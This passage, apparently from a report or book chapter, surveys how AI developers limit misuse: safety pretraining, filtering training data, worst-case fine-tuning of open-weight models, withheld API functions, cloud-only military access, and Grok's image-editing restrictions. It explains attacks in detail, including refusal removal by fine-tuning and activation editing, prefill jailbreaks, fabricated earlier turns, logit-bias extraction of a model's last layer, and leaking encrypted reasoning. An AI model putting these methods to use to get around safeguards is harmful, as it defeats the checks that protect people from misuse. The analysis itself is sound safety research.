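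In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split the pretraining documents into short passages and used a small classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. They inserted the label after the passage and ended the text there if the label was unsafe. The labels were meant to make the model check its own writing as it generates and stop when it produces something harmful. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens this way, then continued the labelling in later training.

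The method worked well in the setting it was designed for, where customers fine-tune a model that the provider still hosts. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for an ordinary model of the same size. When the researchers introduced the labels only after pretraining, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit of checking.

In this test, however, the provider mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a safety check. An attacker with the weights would do neither. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, the success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems raised it from zero to 20.75%. They conclude that keeping a model safe under open-source fine-tuning remains unsolved.

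Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested an attacker who does have the weights and suppresses refusals by editing the model's activations while it runs, much as in the training-free method that Dombrowski's group used. They compared versions of one 1.7-billion-weight model with different kinds of safety pretraining, giving each 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

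The version that combined all the methods resisted the edit best, refusing most harmful prompts both before and after it. Its developers had filtered out unsafe text, rewritten unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagged harmful content and added example refusals. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but answered many of them afterward. This suggests that refusals are harder to edit out when several kinds of training support them.

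Agnihotri and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, though, which an attacker with the weights can do. Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM, a model from the same safety-pretraining project, and the success rate of attacks on it rose above 75%, even with some of its original training examples mixed into the fine-tuning data. Safety pretraining can make one low-effort attack less effective, but there is no good evidence yet that it withstands fine-tuning by someone who controls the whole process.

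### Filtering the training data

The alternative is never to teach the model dangerous knowledge. An attacker who removes the refusals from such a model still has to teach it the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for biology that could help someone make a weapon.

They filtered the training documents in two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which judged whether each document covered the dangerous topics or just ordinary biology.

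The first stage is fast because it only matches words. The second reduces the number of harmless documents the filter throws away. Together they used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For another version, they used the same strict filter in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, so only 5% of the documents in that stage were removed.

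A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. To measure the missing knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model scores each possible answer separately and can't compare them.

The filtered models did no better than chance in this second format. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models protected by circuit breaking. The researchers found no loss of ability in subjects other than biology, or in common sense and reading comprehension.

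### How much fine-tuning a filtered model withstands

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 weight updates. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and by this measure filtering was more than ten times as durable as the methods developers apply after pretraining.

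The tests also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which leaves the knowledge in the weights but disrupts the model's use of it.

| What happens to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about the dangerous topics | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text | No change | Quickly stops working |
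| The prompt contains the missing information | Model uses it | Model has trouble using it |
| Fine-tuning, then a prompt with the missing information | Model uses it | Model uses it |

Companies routinely fine-tune downloaded models on harmless data to suit their own work. If a model relies on circuit breaking, this could unintentionally restore dangerous abilities. Filtering the training data avoids the problem because text on unrelated subjects doesn't contain the missing knowledge.

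The researchers showed this resistance only up to the amount of fine-tuning they tried, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A small company could easily afford that, and a wealthier attacker could train for longer or on more data. As with the four-letter password in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, the strength of the protection depends on how much work the attacker has to do.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about the same topics. They expected this to slow an attacker further, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

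### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Filtering therefore gives much less protection when a model has web search, because it could find such material itself.

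Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant papers.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for single facts but weaker for a capable agent, which could also combine many papers and help the user apply them.

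The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for approved customers.

### When a model can work out what was removed

Filtering is harder when the dangerous knowledge follows from ordinary knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted a statement as harmful if it started from an injury, such as heart failure, and named a drug that would cause it. The same fact was harmless if it started from the drug and named the injury, because patients need to know about side effects.

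Researchers removed all the harmful statements from the training data and trained a small model on the rest. The model could often still work out the harmful answers. An attacker who started the model's answer for it succeeded 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 43.2%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

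The experiment used a toy world and a model with only 135 million weights, so its results are weak evidence about real biology. It does show why the choice of what to filter matters so much. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents on a fairly specialised subject, and the models kept their abilities in other fields. A developer trying to filter out hacking skills would have a harder time, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

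Even in biology, filtering has a drawback for legitimate users. WMDP-Bio includes questions about viral vectors, the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. A model with too little knowledge to help with a weapon may also have too little to help a researcher in this field, who can't get around the limit by proving who they are.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a downloadable model that works with DNA instead of ordinary language. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, it learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of the genetic code, from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model was worse at making predictions about human viruses.

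Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined how easily fine-tuning could reverse this. They used the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights and began with the model's ability to predict viral DNA. The measure was perplexity, which is high when a model finds a sequence surprising:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

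Here $N$ is the length of the sequence and $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each unit of DNA, given the units before it. A model that gives equal probability to each of the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives the correct letter a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on most of the species in a genus, a group of closely related species, and tested it on one they had held back. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end processor, it predicted the unseen species about as well as it predicted the harmless DNA in its original training data. An attacker therefore wouldn't need data on every virus the developers had removed, only on close relatives.

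Fine-tuning on more distant relatives helped much less. When Wei and colleagues held back an entire genus and trained on other genera from the same family, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20% in one family, which did not reach the level for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Leaving out a whole branch of related viruses is therefore much more durable than leaving out individual species.

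The researchers also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations, which is a different task from predicting sequences. They compared its predictions for human viruses with laboratory measurements. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of processor time. This was close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

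Evo 2 already had some of this ability. Without changing the model, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to its activations, using laboratory results for 5,600 mutations. On mutations not used in the fitting, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the laboratory results reached 0.159. A similar formula, fitted to only 37 examples, partly predicted how deadly different strains of influenza are to mice, with a correlation of 0.46. The model had apparently learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to the viruses missing from its training data.

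These results look less hopeful than those of *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies set different standards. A correlation of 0.164 is weak, and ESM 2, which the model matched, is also poor at this task. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say malicious users could not readily exploit the model's current abilities. They did show that the exclusion removed less than its developers' own tests had suggested, and that part of what it removed took little effort to restore.

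Other developers have made different choices. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the makers of ESM3-open, another protein model, filtered viruses and a list of dangerous agents out of its training data. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, blocks certain viral proteins on its web server, but this check by the provider applies only to people who use the server. Protein Set Transformer was itself trained on viruses because its purpose was to study them. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

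The exclusions make the models less useful to virologists. According to *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. The paper presents LucaVirus, a model built for viruses, as an alternative. Excluding data from one model does little to stop an attacker who can download another model trained on that data, so the value of an exclusion depends partly on what other developers release.

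### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, cut several other biology datasets roughly in half and trained the models to refuse, but it assumed that none of this would stop a determined attacker. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

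The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

The released model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained biology version beat the researchers' estimate of how well human experts would do. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

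The hacking version hardly improved. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing seldom helped. The hacking version failed every exercise that simulated breaking into a whole network unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or using tools badly. Better general training could fix these, so the result is not evidence of a lasting limit.

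OpenAI compared the retrained versions with o3, a hosted model it had already judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. On average, it did about as well as o3 in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity.

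The study also gave a less encouraging result for filtering. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI had not halved in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no substantial effect. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly every document on its target topics, because half of a large collection can still contain the same facts many times. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, and acknowledge that this might have made the model more dangerous.

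OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss mostly on what attackers could already get. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model was close to the released version of gpt-oss. The comparison may have overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give its competitors the same hostile fine-tuning. It also covers only models available in August 2025.

This kind of test is more informative than a refusal rate because it measures the model an attacker would end up with. But if every developer uses it, a long series of releases could still reach a dangerous level, even if each adds only a little to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. They expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could eventually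 reach the High level.

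## Functions that AI providers withhold from customers

A provider that keeps its model on its own machines can choose which functions customers can call. As with the bank's missing transfer function, though, customers may find another function that has the same effect as the one withheld.

Providers also withhold functions for reasons other than safety. In the five cases below, their stated reasons range from preventing theft to falling demand, though in one case the provider only hinted at a reason.

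### Token scores and logit bias

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Google let API customers see some of these probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. Customers could also set a logit bias, a number added to a token's score to make the model more or less likely to choose it. OpenAI accepted any bias from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens.

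Developers used logit bias to keep answers to a required form or to imitate some effects of fine-tuning. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could also use logit bias, together with logprobs, to copy part of the model.

They targeted the last layer, which produces the scores. This layer receives a list of $h$ numbers that represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

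$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ numbers and $z$ is the list of $l$ scores. The width of the layer, $h$, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Because $W$ has only $h$ columns, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same $h$ vectors. Suppose a model had a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Anyone who plotted enough of them would see the plane and know that the width was 2.

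With a real model, an attacker sends many random prompts and checks whether each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Once the attacker has $h$ independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. Rounding errors make this cutoff slightly less clear, but on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated the width as 2,047. The same lists also reveal $W$, apart from an unknown $h$-by-$h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

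Commercial APIs showed only a few logprobs at a time, typically for the five likeliest tokens. Carlini and colleagues got the rest by adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens at once, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, $R$. If $y_i$ is the logprob that the API reports for one of the four tokens and $y_R$ the logprob for $R$, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

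Turning scores into logprobs subtracts the same amount from every score, so the differences between scores stay the same. The attacker repeats the process with other groups of four until they know every score relative to $R$.

To find a width of 2,048, an attacker needs the scores of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million scores. At four scores per request, that takes just over a million requests. The attack on OpenAI's babbage model, which had this width, took fewer than 4 million requests and cost $2.

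| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

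The theft did little damage. Width is a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. But the last layer is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical consequences. They considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed model of this kind.

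Hiding the logprobs alone would not have stopped the researchers. An attacker who can still set a token's bias can raise it until the model picks that token, and the amount needed reveals the token's score. The best version of this attack took 3.7 requests per score, compared with one request per four scores when logprobs were visible. The researchers suspected that other settings, such as the one that controls randomness, could leak scores too.

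Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences. A provider could remove logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens. It could also stop customers from using logit bias and logprobs in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had already imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt. A provider could also add noise to the scores, which could make them less useful to everyone, or pad the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

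OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. Carlini and colleagues say the changes resembled their suggestions and made the attack harder or more expensive, but they don't specify what each company did. The changes were security measures, meant mainly to protect the companies' own property. Developers who relied on logit bias to control answers had the most to lose, although a list of forbidden tokens would still be enough for some of them.

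### Starting the model's answer

Developers who used Claude through Anthropic's API could once write the beginning of its answer, which is called prefilling. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax describes a program that asks Claude to extract a name. The program started the answer with a curly bracket, the label "name" and an opening quotation mark. Claude would then normally continue with the name, and the program could read it without first removing a sentence such as "Here is the name you asked for".

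Prefilling also helped people get around refusals. Customers who began Claude's answer with "Sure" could skip the point where Claude was most likely to decline.

Anthropic's API has rejected requests that end with an unfinished answer, called a prefill, since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, by the developer cormierjohn, reports the error for Opus 4.7, reached through the data company Databricks: "This model does not support assistant message prefill." Ordinary code checks the request, so the limit does not depend on how Claude would have responded.

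Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" when announcing the change, but does not explicitly give misuse as the reason. Misuse is still the most likely reason, because the remark appears among the safety findings.

Customers can still make up complete earlier turns in which Claude appears to have helped with something harmful, and then ask it to continue. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was vulnerable to this, though less so than other models. The API can't simply reject earlier answers, because a customer's software normally sends the whole conversation back with each new message, so resistance to made-up turns depends on training. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also start its answers however they like.

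Developers had to rewrite programs that used prefilling, and ProAndMax complains that Anthropic gave no notice period. Anthropic's migration guide recommends instructions in the prompt or structured outputs, which make answers follow a format the developer specifies. ProAndMax published a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the answer with the same text, but this is a weaker substitute because Claude may not follow the instruction. Structured outputs are more dependable for data but less suited to producing a particular opening sentence.

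The change also affected programs whose developers were not trying to use prefilling. Agno, which makes software for building agents, found that some of its users' conversations ended with a turn by Claude, which caused malformed requests or failures without any error message. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the software now adds a user message to the end of such conversations.

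Anthropic has since removed another control over Claude's responses. Developers can no longer force Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 to call a tool, though they can still let the model decide whether to call one or forbid it to call any.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

In August 2024, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of its main models. Customers uploaded examples, and OpenAI trained a custom version that only they could use through the API. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promised better performance and accuracy. In a 2025 report, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

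The company is now closing the service in three steps, according to the schedule published by OpenAI:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers of the self-serve service |

Customers can keep using an existing fine-tuned model until OpenAI shuts down the model it is based on. For many of them, that date is January 14, 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

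Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so closing self-serve fine-tuning takes away one way to remove them from OpenAI's hosted models. But there is no evidence that OpenAI closed it for this reason. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers, which says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that OpenAI sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

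The timetable also looks more like the end of a product than a response to misuse. OpenAI let active customers continue for eight months and cut off others because they had stopped using the service. OpenAI's policy on retiring models allows shorter notice for safety reasons, so the company could presumably have acted faster here if it had considered the service dangerous.

Some developers agree that most companies no longer need fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with better prompts and tools. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for the approach that Abdullin recommends.

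Others can't easily replace what they built. One user in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* fine-tunes GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters, and says that prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent personality. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another developer worries that they wasted money on models that will stop working. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the GPT-4.1 models' shutdown, though a reply had predicted six.

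OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning limits what people can do with its models, but does little to limit fine-tuning in general. Sawers reports that in May 2026 Google offered fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon offered it for Claude. Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model.

### Editing the conversation before Claude's reasoning

Claude may work through a problem in writing before it answers. The API returns this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks" that customers can store but can't read. When the conversation continues, the customer's software sends the blocks back with the earlier messages. Anthropic's system decrypts them so that Claude can use its previous reasoning.

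Anthropic encrypts the reasoning to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the steps that lead to an answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers got around the encryption by editing the part of the conversation before a thinking block and getting Claude, which could still read the block, to print the reasoning in it. Complete mediation is meant to prevent this kind of gap.

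When a developer returns a thinking block, the API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages are the same ones that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then continues without seeing its earlier reasoning.

The rule against editing conversations applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. Anyone with an older account can still edit conversations on those four models.

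On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a second check lets only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, have Claude read it. This protects private information if someone leaks a transcript, and makes it harder for people to move their collected reasoning to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. For example, earlier models can't read reasoning blocks from Fable 5.1. Without this restriction, a customer could give a block to the older model with the weakest safeguards.

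Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is partly that a model trained by distillation can gain abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built to prevent cyberattacks and weapons development. The rule also serves the company's commercial interest in preventing competitors from copying its models.

The rule makes Claude's private reasoning harder to obtain, but customers can still collect its ordinary answers and train a model on them. Anthropic relies on classifiers to detect this, which is harder when customers use thousands of fake accounts.

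Some legitimate software also edits earlier turns. Many agents replace the oldest messages with a summary when a conversation becomes too large or expensive to send in full. Others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic now offers test versions of functions that summarise old messages or change tools without breaking the rule, but developers must adapt their programs to use them. Dropping the thinking blocks is quicker, but it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude generates, and therefore the customer's bill.

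People who use Claude's own apps or Claude Code don't have to change anything. Some API customers may save money, because Anthropic can reuse more of its earlier processing when a conversation stays the same.

### Cloud-only access for the US military

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI models for classified work at the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Hours earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models.

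OpenAI set three "red lines" for its agreement with the military. The military may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that providing the models only through cloud servers helps enforce these rules. OpenAI does not put them on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone.

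OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon has to make decisions in real time, and an enemy could easily cut its connection to a data centre. Without a copy of the model that runs on the weapon, the military can't build a weapon that depends on one.

This rules out a drone that runs OpenAI's model after losing its connection. It also means the military doesn't get the weights, so OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards around the model and can update them. Systems in the cloud are also easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*.

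A model running in the cloud can still direct a weapon. For example, it could read surveillance reports, rank possible targets, choose one and send its location to a drone. A small image-recognition program on the drone would then guide it through the last few seconds. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often divide the work in a similar way, with a cheap onboard computer recognising the target and the rest of the processing done in the cloud.

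Anthropic rejected the distinction between cloud and edge because battlefield drones can connect to data centres through networks in which each device relays data for the others, according to reporting in *The Atlantic* that Transformer cites. The military has good reason to keep those connections open, because the most powerful models run in data centres. Jamming would still disrupt a weapon that relied on the cloud, so OpenAI's restriction makes such a weapon less dependable but not impossible.

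| Possible use | Does cloud-only access prevent it? | Main remaining restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A drone runs the model without a connection | Yes | None needed while OpenAI supplies no such copy |
| The model directs a connected drone | No | Contract, classifiers and OpenAI staff |
| The model recommends targets and a person decides | No | Contract and military rules on human judgment |
| The model searches records on people in the US | No | Contract, surveillance law and classifiers |

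The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's red line. The contract allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, the directive requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

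Critics asked what would happen if the government loosened its rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not weaken its terms. That is a reasonable answer about future rules, but the military still has the discretion that the current directive gives it.

OpenAI also plans to run classifiers to detect violations. A source familiar with the negotiations told *The Verge* that the classifiers can't confirm whether a person reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action that the government considers legal.

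OpenAI, by contrast, says it has full control over its safeguards and can independently verify that the military respects the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance will work with the department, and OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about the military's use of its technology. Both statements could be true, because deciding what safeguards to run is different from deciding whether to carry out a strike.

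Outsiders have little evidence to settle the dispute. The Intercept (2026) objected from the start that the public would have to take OpenAI's assurances on trust. It later sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the pages include one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks.

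In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of an earlier military contract. A separate page, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an update with the same version number.

OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the document was an earlier draft. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but hours later withdrew the statement and said the department needed more time to investigate. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft, so it is unclear what OpenAI signed. Even so, a low refusal rate would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had turned off its classifiers.

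Cloud-only access offers no protection against surveillance, because analysts would normally search large collections of records in a data centre. OpenAI relied on existing law to limit surveillance, but Tech Policy Press pointed out that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. On March 2, OpenAI announced additional contract terms that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

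In July, OpenAI published broader principles for its national security work. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that they apply to the existing agreement and are consistent with its three original restrictions. Yet the principles leave considerable room for autonomy. OpenAI writes that human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the conditions for using a system, including the type of target, area and duration. OpenAI gives uses related to targeting closer scrutiny but does not categorically forbid them.

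Under these principles, a commander could set the limits of an operation and let a system choose targets within them, if OpenAI judged the level of human control appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the February promise that nobody would use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles list contracts, rules for model behaviour, audit logs and classifiers among the possible safeguards, but don't mention cloud-only access. They cover many kinds of partnership, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI has dropped the restriction from this agreement.

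In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported the ban on directing autonomous weapons as OpenAI's position. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. Such legislation could set limits that don't depend on where a model runs or what one supplier negotiated.

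## Grok's image editing: one route closed, others left open

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok on its own servers, so it can decide what people may do through each route to Grok's image model. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, xAI restricted the most visible route and left others open.

Around December 29, 2025, xAI began letting people edit photographs that others had posted on X, the social network it owns. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), users could ask the Grok account on X for a change, and the account would post the edited picture publicly. They could also choose "Edit image" on any picture on X, or use Grok's separate website or app. Grok did not check whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

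On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Requests rose sharply, and many users asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs or put them in sexual poses.

### Counting the images

The largest independent count is in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Using data from a company that collects posts on X, the reporters found that the Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify pictures of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

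The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Its share is higher partly because it also counted men and children. It identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could add further error.

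Neither method could establish how many of the people shown had consented. Both counts cover only images the Grok account posted publicly, so they exclude images that people made privately on the website or app.

### What each restriction covered

On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but TechSpot reports that the change only blocked free users' requests in public replies. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in X's mobile app. The separate Grok app had not changed.

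On January 14, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also announced a block in countries where such images were illegal, which it said applied "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X did not mention Grok's separate website or app in either measure.

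The Associated Press checked the next morning and found that free users could still edit images with the button on X, on the Grok website and in the Grok app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis. *The Verge* tested Grok in Britain, where the country block applied, and could still undress pictures of real women on X's website and mobile apps, often just by rewording the request. On January 16, *The Guardian* reported that it had made short videos of real women being stripped to bikinis and posted them on X.

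| Route to Grok | Paywall, January 8–9 | Rule on revealing clothing, January 14 | Country block, January 14 | What reporters found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Covered | Covered | Covered | Largely ignored bikini requests but made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
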